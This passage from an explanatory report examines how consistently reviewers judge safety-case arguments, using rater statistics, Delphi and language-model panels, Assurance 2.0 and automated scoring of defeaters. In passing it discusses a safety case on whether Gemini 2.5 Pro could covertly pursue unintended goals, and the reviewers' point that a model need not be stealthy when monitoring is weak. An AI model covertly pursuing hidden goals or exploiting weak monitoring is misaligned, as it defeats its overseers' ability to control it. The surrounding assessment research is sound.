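The ISA (independent safety assurance) Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) is for independent assessors of safety cases. It advises assessors to learn about the system and its significance for safety, then decide how rigorous the assessment should be, before writing the plan. This makes the depth of review a deliberate choice, but two assessors who plan separately could still choose different depths. The guidance doesn't provide evidence about how often this happens.

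Standards are only a partial guide to when a reviewer can stop. In principle, a reviewer could stop after checking every requirement, but Stålhane and Myklebust note that safety standards often scatter requirements throughout a document, making it hard to know whether a safety case has covered them all.

### A study that could separate the causes

An experimenter could separate most of these causes by having many reviewers assess several arguments in several notations. The study might use six arguments of similar length, three about railway signalling and three about medical devices, and 48 reviewers, half from each industry. The experimenter would plant ten defects in each argument, including missing evidence, irrelevant premises and ambiguous wording, and write it in GSN, in prose and as a table.

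Nobody can read the same argument for the first time twice, so each reviewer would see each argument in only one notation. Three groups of 16 would rotate:

| Group | Arguments 1 and 2 | Arguments 3 and 4 | Arguments 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GSN | Prose | Table |
| 2 | Prose | Table | GSN |
| 3 | Table | GSN | Prose |

Each pair of arguments would include one from each industry, and each reviewer would read all six arguments in random order. Reviewers would have an hour's training in GSN beforehand. The experimenter would record how much each reviewer had used each notation at work, to help distinguish the effect of a notation from the effect of familiarity with it.

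Half of the reviewers would get top claims with a numerical target, and the other half would get top claims worded only as "acceptably safe". Half of each group would receive full test reports, and the rest would receive short summaries. Reviewers would stay in the same condition for all six arguments, because someone who has seen a numerical target in one argument may apply it to the next.

Each review would last four hours. Reviewers would press a button when they would normally have stopped, then carry on until the time was up. Comparing their lists at the button press with their lists at four hours could show how much disagreement came from stopping at different times.

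After listing defects and giving a confidence percentage, each reviewer would see every defect anyone had reported in that argument, along with the planted defects and a few false ones. The reviewer would mark each as real or not and rate its seriousness. A reviewer who accepts a defect they had left out probably overlooked it, while one who rejects it is probably applying a different standard. The false defects are necessary because people may accept almost anything on an official-looking list.

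Reviewers would also repeat one review two months later, because people do not always agree with their own earlier judgments. Students' repeated assessments showed this in one of the experiments Graydon and Holloway examined. Without repeat reviews, this inconsistency would look like disagreement between reviewers.

The experimenter could then divide up the variation in the confidence scores. The figures below are invented and leave out any effect a notation has on all reviewers equally.

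| Source of variation | What a large value would suggest | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Reviewers see real differences between the arguments | 100 |
| Reviewer | Some people are stricter than others about everything | 120 |
| Reviewer and argument together | People differ over particular arguments, perhaps because of what they know | 100 |
| Reviewer and notation together | Notations affect some people differently from others | 20 |
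| Remainder | People are inconsistent from one occasion to the next | 60 |

The variances total 400, so the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. The arguments account for 100 of the 400, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.25. Suppose these figures are for reviewers who read the vague claims, and that among reviewers who had a numerical target, the variance between reviewers is only 40 and the total is 320. The correlation for the second group would be 100/320, or 0.31, and vague claims would explain much of the apparent difference in strictness. If railway engineers agreed with one another more about railway arguments than about medical ones, and medical reviewers did the reverse, domain knowledge would probably explain much of the third row.

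Studies should compare the spread of judgments as well as the averages, because GSN could, for example, help every reviewer find two more defects without making their lists any more alike. But differences in spread are hard to detect. With 24 reviewers in each condition and a single argument, one standard deviation would have to be about 1.5 times the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

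Seven four-hour reviews by each of 48 people would take 1,344 hours, or 168 working days, not counting training or time spent marking defects as real. A company could start with a 96-hour study, giving 24 reviewers one argument in one notation, with a numerical target in half the copies. The standard deviation in one group would have to be nearly twice that in the other to stand out, so the study could detect only a large effect of vague wording.

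## Whether pooling and discussion make judgments reliable

A company whose reviewers disagree can hire more of them and combine their judgments. In a study of intelligence reports, a single rater's scores were too inconsistent to rely on, but the average of three raters' scores was reasonably repeatable. However, averaging does not remove a mistake that all the reviewers make, and discussion can suppress an objection that only one of them raised. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in reviews of assurance arguments.

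### Merging, averaging and discussing

Suppose five reviewers read the argument for the warehouse cart. Four are 95% confident in the top claim. The fifth noticed that the braking trials used an old version of the software and is only 40% confident.

If the safety manager merges the reviewers' lists of defects, the combined list includes the software problem but also any false alarms, and it does not show how confident anyone should be in the cart.

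If the manager averages the reviewers' confidence, the result is 84%. This figure is easy to compare with a threshold and depends less on who was on the panel than one reviewer's answer would, but it hides the software problem.

If the five reviewers meet, the fifth can explain the problem, and the other four may lower their confidence. Or one of the four may know that the update changed only the colour of a warning light, and the fifth may become more confident. Merging and averaging don't allow this kind of learning. But the fifth may also give way just because the other four disagree, and the panel would then end up close to 95% without having learned anything.

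The choice of average also affects how much weight the doubters' estimates carry. Suppose twelve experts split nine to three, as in the 2007 experiment, and the nine put a safety function's failure probability at 0.003 while the three doubters put it at 0.1. The ordinary mean is 0.027, in the SIL 1 band. The median is 0.003 and the geometric mean is about 0.007, both in the SIL 2 band.

### The reliability of an average

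The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average will be. If r is the reliability of one rater, as an intraclass correlation, and k is the number of raters, then

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, pooling three raters gives a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and pooling five gives 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77. Reaching 0.90 would take 14 raters, because each additional rater helps less than the one before.

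To see why the formula works, suppose the variance in one rater's scores is 100. A reliability of 0.4 means that 40 of this comes from differences between the arguments and 60 from the rater and random error. Averaging three raters' scores leaves the 40 unchanged and divides the 60 by three, so the reliability becomes 40 / (40 + 20) = 0.67. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent and so partly cancel.

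Errors that all reviewers share do not cancel, and the formula counts them as real differences between the arguments. Suppose that half of the 40 reflects how good each argument is and half reflects how well its author writes, which impresses every reviewer equally.

| Raters | Reliability of the average | Share of variance that reflects the argument's quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
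| 5 | 0.77 | 38% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 50% |

The average of an unlimited panel would be perfectly repeatable, but half of what it measured would be prose style. An error of the same size on every argument would not affect reliability. If every reviewer is ten points too confident about every argument, the average will also be ten points too confident.

Averaging is most useful when people err in opposite directions. In Strigini's embankment example, the midpoint between the two clusters of predictions would have been closer to the true height than at least one of the clusters.

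### Fifteen raters and 64 intelligence reports

The most relevant experiment on averaging comes from intelligence analysis. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has a rubric for judging analysts' reports. It has nine criteria, such as clear and logical argumentation and the proper expression of uncertainty (van Gelder, 2019, *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*). Raters score most of them from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent).

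Van Gelder's research group, the SWARM Project, tested whether people could apply the rubric consistently. It recruited 15 people who had done postgraduate work in the arts or humanities and had marked essays before. They trained for two hours, scoring sample reports and discussing their differences until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. Each person then scored the same 64 reports alone over four days, using eight of the criteria. The reports were answers to four invented intelligence problems, each containing all the information needed to solve it.

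| Raters averaged | Intraclass correlation | Spearman–Brown prediction from one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column gives predictions calculated from the single-rater figure. Their close match with the group figures does not independently confirm the formula, because the researchers calculated the group figures from the same individual scores, using essentially the same assumptions.

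Individual reliability was poor despite the training, and the researchers advised using at least three raters. Reliability with three raters only just reaches 0.60, which they count as good. On Koo and Li's stricter scale, even reliability with 15 raters falls slightly short of excellent. The researchers expected real intelligence problems to be harder than their invented ones.

Dropping the rubric's criterion on charts and other visual information raised the three-rater reliability figure from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of raters. A company whose reviewers score inconsistently should probably check for a badly chosen question before hiring more reviewers.

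The raters also felt that the rubric encouraged box-ticking, in which a rater looks for superficial signs of quality, such as headings that separate facts from assumptions. This could be a shared error, and if every rater gives credit for such headings, averaging their scores will make that credit more consistent.

Van Gelder also points out that adding up the scores for different criteria could give a high total to a report full of logical errors. With eight criteria worth three points each, a report with zero for logic and full marks for everything else would get 21 out of 24. One solution is to require a minimum score for logic. That would make sense for assurance arguments too, since one broken step can leave the top claim unsupported.

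In the official procedure, two raters agree on a joint evaluation and a third checks it. The experiment's figure of 0.61 is for an average of three separate ratings, so it does not show how reliable the official procedure is.

Two smaller experiments tested whether discussion beforehand makes raters more consistent. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) had students in London apply the same rubric. In the first experiment, the students had no training, and the intraclass correlation for three raters was 0.29. In the second, groups of two or three first spent 45 minutes studying a practice report and agreeing on how to score it, and the correlation was 0.61.

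The improvement looks large, but the 95% intervals overlap widely, running from −0.33 to 0.65 and from −0.10 to 0.89. The second experiment also reused the reports that had produced the least agreement in the first. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would have tended to rise anyway. Students who had practised together then rated the same report, so they may have shared an interpretation that another group would have rejected.

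The ratings may also have become more accurate. Their correlation with scores from people who knew the problems well rose from 0.29 to 0.61. But the second experiment used only 13 reports, so this is uncertain too.

### How far this carries over to assurance arguments

The arithmetic applies to any scores whose errors are at least partly independent. The figure of 0.37 may not apply to assurance cases, because most are much more complex than the intelligence reports. Each rater assessed about 16 reports a day, and none required specialist knowledge. Differences in reviewers' knowledge and access to evidence could make a single reviewer of an assurance case less reliable. If a single reviewer's reliability were 0.2, pooling three reviewers would raise it to only 0.43, and it would take six to reach 0.60. The advice to use at least three reviewers is therefore not a safe rule for assurance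 arguments.

Using more reviewers would also take a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their joint review took about four person-months, so three separate reviews of that depth would take about one person-year.

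The choice of reviewers matters as well as the number. The 15 raters had similar academic backgrounds, which may have given them similar blind spots. A panel with a safety engineer, a warehouse manager and a battery specialist might agree less about the cart and still produce a better average.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to let experts learn from one another without letting the most senior or most talkative person dominate. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. A typical study, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe it, goes like this:

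1. An organiser gives every expert the same question and background material.
2. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
3. A facilitator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying who made them.
4. The experts read the summary and privately revise their estimates or leave them as they are.
5. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle down or the planned rounds are over, and then combines the final estimates.

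In the cart example, the other four reviewers would learn about the old software without knowing that the most junior person on the panel had noticed it, so they could not dismiss the problem on that basis.

A study with three rounds typically takes three or four months. One variation is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the experts first make individual estimates, then discuss them openly, and then estimate again in private.

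Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this protocol in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to estimate how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lay between those two. The full model for one type of attack required up to 50 such sets of numbers from each expert.

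Two panels that follow such a procedure can still disagree. Lorenz and Fritz discuss an earlier study in which two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that criminals would succeed in developing malware with help from AI models of varying ability. Both panels had two rounds, but their mean estimates still differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. A difference of that size could easily decide whether a company that requires 75% confidence approves a system. This single comparison does not show how often such disagreement happens, or how far apart the panels would have been without the second round.

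### Language models as panellists

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models to estimate the probability of individual claims and defeaters. The researchers assigned 40 different expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst, across 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each copy gave a probability, then saw a summary of the panel's answers and answered again. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds.

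The final answer was an average that gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed little between rounds. This seems like a mistake, because the extra rounds are meant to let panellists change their minds. A panellist who answered 80%, 80% and 81% would get about twenty times as much weight as one who answered 80%, read a good counterargument, and then answered 60% twice.

The researchers tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those from Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts. But a panel can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a panel that answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated.

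The panel then assessed eight defeaters from a template for a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. For example, it put the probability that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down at 67%. Across ten runs for each defeater, the standard deviations were four to seven percentage points. The panel's estimates were therefore fairly repeatable, but nobody knew the true probabilities.

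In the same work, one small part of the safety case had seven components that all had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in that part would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A panel whose answers vary by several percentage points from run to run would be too imprecise for this, unless its answers varied much less near 100%.

Later studies have tested similar panels on other questions about risk. Murray and colleagues compared their nine experts with five simulated ones based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps because their roles did little to vary their reasoning.

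Lorenz and Fritz found stronger evidence of accuracy for tasks with known answers. Their panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, and the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.91 to 0.98. But the panels could see other agents' results on the same tasks, and reviewers of a new safety case rarely have such a close comparison.

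Their study also contains an example of a shared error, in the answers to a question about the size of ransom payments. According to the background material, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid an average of $550,000. The question was about the $550,000, but four of the five panellists in each panel started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. Averaging more panellists would not have fixed this. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the panellists' reasoning, and after they reworded the question, most of the gap between the models and the human experts disappeared.

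These tests cover cybersecurity and, in one case, rising sea levels. No published study seems to have checked whether a panel of language models can judge the claims in a real assurance case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes simulated experts as a possible supplement to or replacement for human experts. According to the report, existing forecasting benchmarks do not cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Newer models may well do better than those tested, but a more capable model could still make all of its simulated experts overlook the same problems.

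### Conformity and the lone objection

Discussion can make people agree without making them more accurate. In the study by Lorenz and Fritz, simulated experts based on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before they saw one another's arguments and 0.5 points afterwards. But when the same simulated expert ran on two different models, its answers differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 points after. The two panels had each nearly reached a consensus on a different answer.

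Human experts who answered the same questions also moved towards their panel's average, although they did not give the average as a reason for changing their answers. A measure of the spread in their answers fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. Some may have conformed, and others may have learned something or corrected a mistake. Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, so the data cannot show whether a correct minority gave in.

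Some ways of assessing experts also work against a correct minority. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose judgments were far from the group's average also reported more uncertainty, which the researchers regard as a rational response to disagreement. That is sensible if all the experts have the same information, as the researchers assume. But a reviewer who is the only one to notice that the braking trials used the wrong software has good reason to be confident in a judgment far from the average.

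The usual reply is that reviewers can record their own judgments before any discussion, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. The six reviewers of the DeepMind safety case first read it separately and wrote down their doubts. Between them, they had already noticed many of the problems they later developed in detail, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more.

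The written record also helped at the end, when the reviewers went back to their first lists and found a few significant points that the team had never developed. Without the lists, they might not have known that anything was missing. One point was that a model would not need to be stealthy if nobody was monitoring it effectively. Another was that the safety case treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. The reviewers say they might have developed these points given more time, so conformity may not have caused the omissions.

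Recording first judgments makes later changes visible, though it does not stop people from conforming. If the fifth reviewer of the cart goes from 40% to 95%, the manager can ask why. A good answer would be that the update only affected a warning light, which somebody can check. If the reviewer's only reason is that the others were confident, the manager should keep the 40% on file and find out which software the braking trials used.

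## Whether formal logic or automated scoring can replace judgment

A company could try to depend on fewer judgments instead of combining more of them. Some engineers want authors to write arguments strictly enough for software to check part of the logic. Others want software to score defeaters or review the whole argument. These methods make some answers repeatable, but nobody seems to have shown that they make reviews more accurate. In one study, a program that apparently gave every defeater the same score did almost as well as the program the researchers recommend.

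### How Assurance 2.0 divides the work

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, keep logic and probability apart because they think probability is a poor tool for finding gaps in reasoning. In their method, a case goes through roughly these steps:

1. The author builds the argument from five permitted kinds of step. One kind divides a claim into parts, for example, and another connects a claim to evidence.
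2. Software checks the structure. There must be a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence, a declared assumption or a doubt that somebody has accepted.
3. People judge whether the subclaims in each step really entail the claim above them, and whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. Anyone who doubts a step attaches a defeater to it. The software then marks every claim that depends on the step as unsupported until somebody resolves the doubt.
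5. If the argument passes, its author can calculate a probability for the top claim.

Only the second step is fully automatic. Bloomfield and Rushby call the third "straightforward", meaning that what people have to do is clear, not that it is easy.

### What this settles in the cart argument

The original argument for the warehouse cart infers "The cart is acceptably safe to operate in Warehouse 4" from two subclaims, "The cart stops before it hits a person" and "The cart does not shed its load". If one reviewer thinks this reasoning is complete and another thinks a premise is missing, the second reviewer is right and can prove it without inspecting the cart. If a battery fire is possible, both subclaims could be true and the top claim false.

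Assurance 2.0 requires the author to fill the gap with a "side-claim", such as "No other hazard could make the cart unacceptably dangerous". The step then has the form

side-claim and subclaim 1 and subclaim 2 → top claim

and both reviewers can accept that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. They may still disagree about whether the side-claim is true, but that is a narrower question, and a battery specialist can help to answer it.

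The braking trials are harder. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what somebody measured from what the measurement is supposed to show. The measured claim might be that the cart stopped in time in all 200 trials with a dummy, and the useful claim is that it stops before hitting a person. Writing the two separately makes it easier to notice the assumptions behind the useful claim, such as that nobody has changed the software since the trials.

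Reviewers who agree on all of that can still disagree about whether 200 trials are enough. If there were no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the cart fails to stop less than about 1.5% of the time. One reviewer may accept that limit because the sensor's fault analysis is also reassuring, while another may think the analysis adds little.

To judge the strength of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how far it changed the reviewer's mind. One of their measures, which comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

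log (confidence after seeing the evidence ÷ confidence before)

In their example, a rise in confidence from 50% to 90% gives 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". Suppose two reviewers both end up 99% confident that the cart stops in time, but the first started at 50% and the second at 90%. The measure gives 0.30 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The trials persuaded the first reviewer, while the second mostly believed the claim already. The final percentages alone would not show this. The measure does not show which reviewer had the better starting point.

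Defeaters preserve a lone reviewer's objection better than averaging does. If only one of five reviewers notices that the trials used old software, that reviewer's defeater leaves the top claim unsupported until somebody deals with it. But the assessment tool treats every step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater. If nobody notices a problem with the battery, for example, the argument passes. Two panels that notice different defects can therefore still get opposite results from the same tool.

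Reviewers can also disagree about which doubts to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a case to keep "residual" doubts if the risk from each is below some threshold and there are not too many. One reviewer might count doubts about the old software as residual while another insists on new trials.

Disagreements about probability also remain. Suppose the reviewers accept the cart argument as sound and are 95% confident in the claim about stopping, 98% in the claim about loads and 90% in the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways to combine these figures. Multiplying them gives 84%, and subtracting all the doubts from 100% gives 83%. A reviewer only 70% confident in the side-claim would get 65% or 63%.

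Deleting the claim about loads would raise the product from 84% to 86%, even though the argument would be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this oddity but reply that the shortened argument would no longer be sound without further changes. They say the absolute values mean little and the calculations are for comparing arguments. In August 2025 they added a note saying that they no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because they had developed more precise ones.

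*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes dividing each judgment into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and using software to combine these across the whole argument. Reviewers who enter the same judgments should get the same result, but they still have to agree on what to enter.

### Whether formalising arguments is worth the cost

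In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that formal logic solves a problem reviewers actually have. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising assurance arguments or similar ones. The proposals ranged from stricter rules for diagrams to full symbolic logic. None of the papers gave substantial evidence that formalising helps, or even that the errors it would prevent occur in practice.

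Software can check the form of an argument but not what its words mean. Graydon gives a computer the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. The computer proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river, but a person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings.

Greenwell's reviewers found 45 fallacies in three real safety cases, and Graydon points out that none of the seven types they found is strictly a fallacy of form. A proof checker might therefore have caught none of them. For example, an author might believe that premises about specifying the flight crews' training show that the training is valid. The author can write this as a rule, and the checker will apply it.

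Graydon also argues that making an argument deductive can move the uncertainty into its premises without reducing it. For example, an argument might say that engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with all those they found, so they have dealt with all hazards. This is not deductive, because they may have missed one. Changing the first premise to "The engineers identified all hazards" makes it deductive, but nobody can be sure that the new premise is true. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may also be unable to read symbolic logic.

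One argument for formalising assurance arguments is that it could save reviewers' time. Graydon quotes earlier papers in which Rushby proposed letting software check whatever it could, so that experts could concentrate on the rest. Rushby had seen such software find subtle flaws in his own proofs, but he called the proposals speculative and wanted experiments to test them.

Assurance 2.0 avoids part of Graydon's objection because its claims stay in ordinary language, so readers do not need to know symbolic logic. It still has the Desert Bank problem, since its software does not interpret the claims either. Bloomfield and Rushby treat moving the uncertainty as a benefit, because a side-claim puts the doubt in one place where everyone can challenge it.

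In the whole-airspace case, for example, the author would have needed a side-claim that the airspace as a whole is safe if every region is safe, and a reviewer asked to approve that claim might well think of handovers between regions. However, both of Greenwell's reviewers noticed this problem without a side-claim. It is more important to know whether side-claims help reviewers find defects they would otherwise miss, which an experimenter could test by planting defects in arguments.

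In one of several experiments Graydon suggests, volunteers would judge whether evidence is sufficient, and the experimenter would measure how formalisation affects their speed and how closely they agree. Neither Graydon nor Bloomfield and Rushby report such an experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the best ways to raise and manage defeaters need further evaluation.

### A program that scores defeaters

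Rohlinger and colleagues automate the smaller task of scoring the defeaters that GPT-4 wrote for the cruise control and CERN cases. Their program predicts whether a reviewer would give 0, 1 or 2 to each defeater's explanation of what is wrong and why it matters.

The program first uses BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn the defeater's text into 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. A classifier uses these to estimate how likely each score is. A further classifier combines the estimates with four facts about how the defeater relates to the assurance case, such as whether it names a particular element and how similar its wording is to that element's. (A simple search for references to numbered elements scores the "where" part.)

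The researchers trained the program on 74 defeaters, including 71 to which the two human reviewers had given the same "what" and "why" scores. They tested it on 92 disputed defeaters and report an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of defeaters the program gave a certain score that should have had it) with recall (the share of defeaters that should have had that score that the program gave it to).

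The 0.84 is for a "general" match with the two reviewers, a term the paper does not define. It seems to count a score as correct if either reviewer gave it. This test is easy to pass, because the reviewers used only 1 and 2 and disagreed about most of these scores, so either answer would usually match at least one of them. Against each reviewer separately, the same program's F1 scores were between 0.43 and 0.69.

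The study also tested a simpler program that used logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In all twelve of its published results, precision is the square of recall, allowing for rounding. That is what happens when a program gives every item the same score. It still did nearly as well in the general comparison:

| Scores predicted | Simpler program (F1) | Main program (F1) |
|---|---|---|
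| Cruise control, what | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Cruise control, why | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| CERN, what | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CERN, why | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The main program was better at one of the four tasks and worse at another, so an average of 0.84 is little evidence that it can distinguish good defeaters from bad ones.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report that their program improved agreement by about 40%. They seem to mean a rise of roughly 0.4 in kappa, from the agreement between the two reviewers to the agreement between the program and each reviewer:

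| Scores compared | Reviewer 1 and Reviewer 2 | Program and Reviewer 1 | Program and Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, what | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Cruise control, why | −0.50 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| CERN, what | −0.18 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| CERN, why | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

The human figures are so low because they cover only the disputed defeaters, and selecting items because reviewers disagreed on them lowers the measured agreement. On the full set, the reviewers' kappas for these scores ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

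The main program's results are all close to 0 in the three rows where agreement started at −0.50, −0.18 and −0.40. A program that gave every defeater the same score would have a kappa of exactly 0 with any reviewer, so it would also appear to raise agreement in those rows. Only the main program's result of 0.34 for the "what" scores in cruise control suggests that it learned something about what the reviewers were looking for, and this is also the task on which it beat the simpler program.

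In the kappa comparison, the program gave the top score 169 times out of 184. Its training probably explains much of this. Outside the test set there were 33 cruise control defeaters, and each reviewer gave 28 of them the top score for "why". A program trained mainly on these has few examples of weak reasoning to learn from.

Reviewers may also dispute a defeater for reasons that are not in its text. An engineer who knows a particular radar well may find an objection to it generic, while another engineer finds the same objection specific. The program compares the defeater's wording with that of the assurance case, which leaves out what either engineer knows about radar. Training the program on cases where reviewers agreed removes contradictory examples, but it does not show who was right about the disputed ones.

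Rohlinger and colleagues describe the program as more objective than human reviewers. It is more repeatable, since it should give the same text the same score every time. But repeatability is not enough, as Graydon and Holloway pointed out about confidence calculations.

A more informative test would check whether the program gives higher scores to the roughly 25% of GPT-4's defeaters that the systems' developers confirmed. If a program gives the top score to 92% of all defeaters, at most 27% of the top-scoring ones can have been confirmed, which is hardly better than the 25% or so expected from choosing at random.

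### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read an argument and raise its own objections, as well as score somebody else's. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, eight of which tested how well a proposed use worked. Some tested models' knowledge of notation, some checked whether models could reproduce what people had written, and others compared models or prompts.

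Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of this evidence showed that the proposals were effective. Many of the examples were small academic ones published before the models' training ended, so the models might have been repeating what they had seen. Matching a person's list also shows only that the model agrees with that person.

*LLMs as Judges*, published later in 2025, tested reviewing more directly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed GSN arguments on whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its form is correct, whether it is explicit enough to judge, and whether it is convincing. These four criteria match the SCSC working group's stages of review.

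There was no correct set of reviews to compare the models' reviews with. Two of the researchers separately scored a sample of the models' reviews and agreed on guidelines. One of them then scored all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the averages across these three qualities and the four criteria.

| Model | Basic instructions | Step-by-step instructions and an example |
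|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 |

Better instructions helped every model, but the averages don't show the large differences between the three qualities. When DeepSeek-R1 was given an example and judged whether arguments were convincing, its reviews scored 1.1 for being informative, meaning it explained its objections fully, but 3.0 for being useful, meaning the objections were only moderately helpful. All the scores come from one assessor, and nobody knows how closely another would have agreed.

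One of the cases concerned a pump that patients use to give themselves painkillers. It used the label G3 for two claims, that the design prevents overdoses and that it prevents underdoses. Only the overdose claim lacked support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported this, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both claims lacked support, apparently because they shared a label. The models also raised objections about documents that the argument mentioned but the researchers had not given them. A human reviewer without the documents might do the same.

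The models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels, though a simple program could find every one. A company doesn't need a language model or a human reviewer to find defects like these.

Agreement between the models' scores was close to chance, so using several models did not remove disagreement. Because the study averages five runs of each review, its published scores do not show how much a model's results varied from run to run. A company could check this by running a current model ten times on the cart argument and counting how often it mentions battery fires. If each independent run has a 30% chance of reporting the problem, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will report it. Somebody would then have to sort through the false alarms from all ten runs, and the extra runs would not help with a defect that the model never detects.

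Newer models may review much better, but Graydon and Lehman's concern about supervision would still apply. Checking a model's review is a different task from reviewing an argument, and they point out that nobody knows how well people do this checking. They suggest comparing a model's help with cheaper alternatives, such as giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters.

For now, the clearest gains in consistency come from simple checks, such as whether a claim has any support beneath it or whether two elements share a label. The researchers compared the scoring program and the language models only with other people's opinions, so their results don't show whether either tool makes judgments about real systems more accurate. If software does the simple checks, reviewers should have more time for questions such as whether 200 braking trials are enough, but nobody seems to have measured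 whether their answers improve.

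## What low agreement means for approval by review

Larger panels and software may not be enough to make reviewers agree, and somebody still has to decide whether a system goes ahead. An approval gate can work tolerably well even when reviewers often disagree, because its performance depends more on how many bad arguments they reject, how many good ones they reject by mistake, and whether they all miss the same defects. Disagreement does the most harm when a developer can choose the reviewer or keep trying new ones.

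### A review as a test with two kinds of error

Like a medical test, a review can go wrong in two ways. The reviewer can accept an argument that fails to establish its top claim, or reject one that succeeds. Call these arguments unsound and sound. (An unsound argument may still be about a safe system, as when a safe cart has poorly documented braking trials.)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 arguments submitted for review are unsound, and each reviewer rejects 60% of the unsound arguments and 10% of the sound ones. These figures are invented because nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A single reviewer would accept 80 unsound arguments and 720 sound ones, so 10% of the accepted arguments would be unsound.

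Suppose two such reviewers read every argument and make their mistakes independently. The chance that both accept an unsound argument is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the chance that both accept a sound one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Verdicts | Unsound arguments | Sound arguments | Total | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 32 | 648 | 680 | 5% |
| One accepts, one rejects | 96 | 144 | 240 | 40% |
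| Both reject | 72 | 8 | 80 | 90% |

The reviewers agree on 760 of the 1,000 arguments, or 76%. Each accepts 80% of them, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. McHugh would call that inadequate. Yet if the company approves a system only when both reviewers accept its argument, the share of accepted arguments that are unsound falls to about 5%, from 10% with a single reviewer. The company also rejects more sound arguments, 152 of them, which raises the share of sound arguments rejected from 10% to 19%.

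When reviewers split, the chance that the argument is unsound rises from 20% to 40%, which supports Strigini's advice to treat disagreement as a reason to recheck the evidence.

Kappa does not reveal these error rates. If half of all arguments were unsound, the same two reviewers' kappa would be almost unchanged at 0.27, but 16% of the arguments they both accepted would be unsound.

### Why agreement cannot validate a gate

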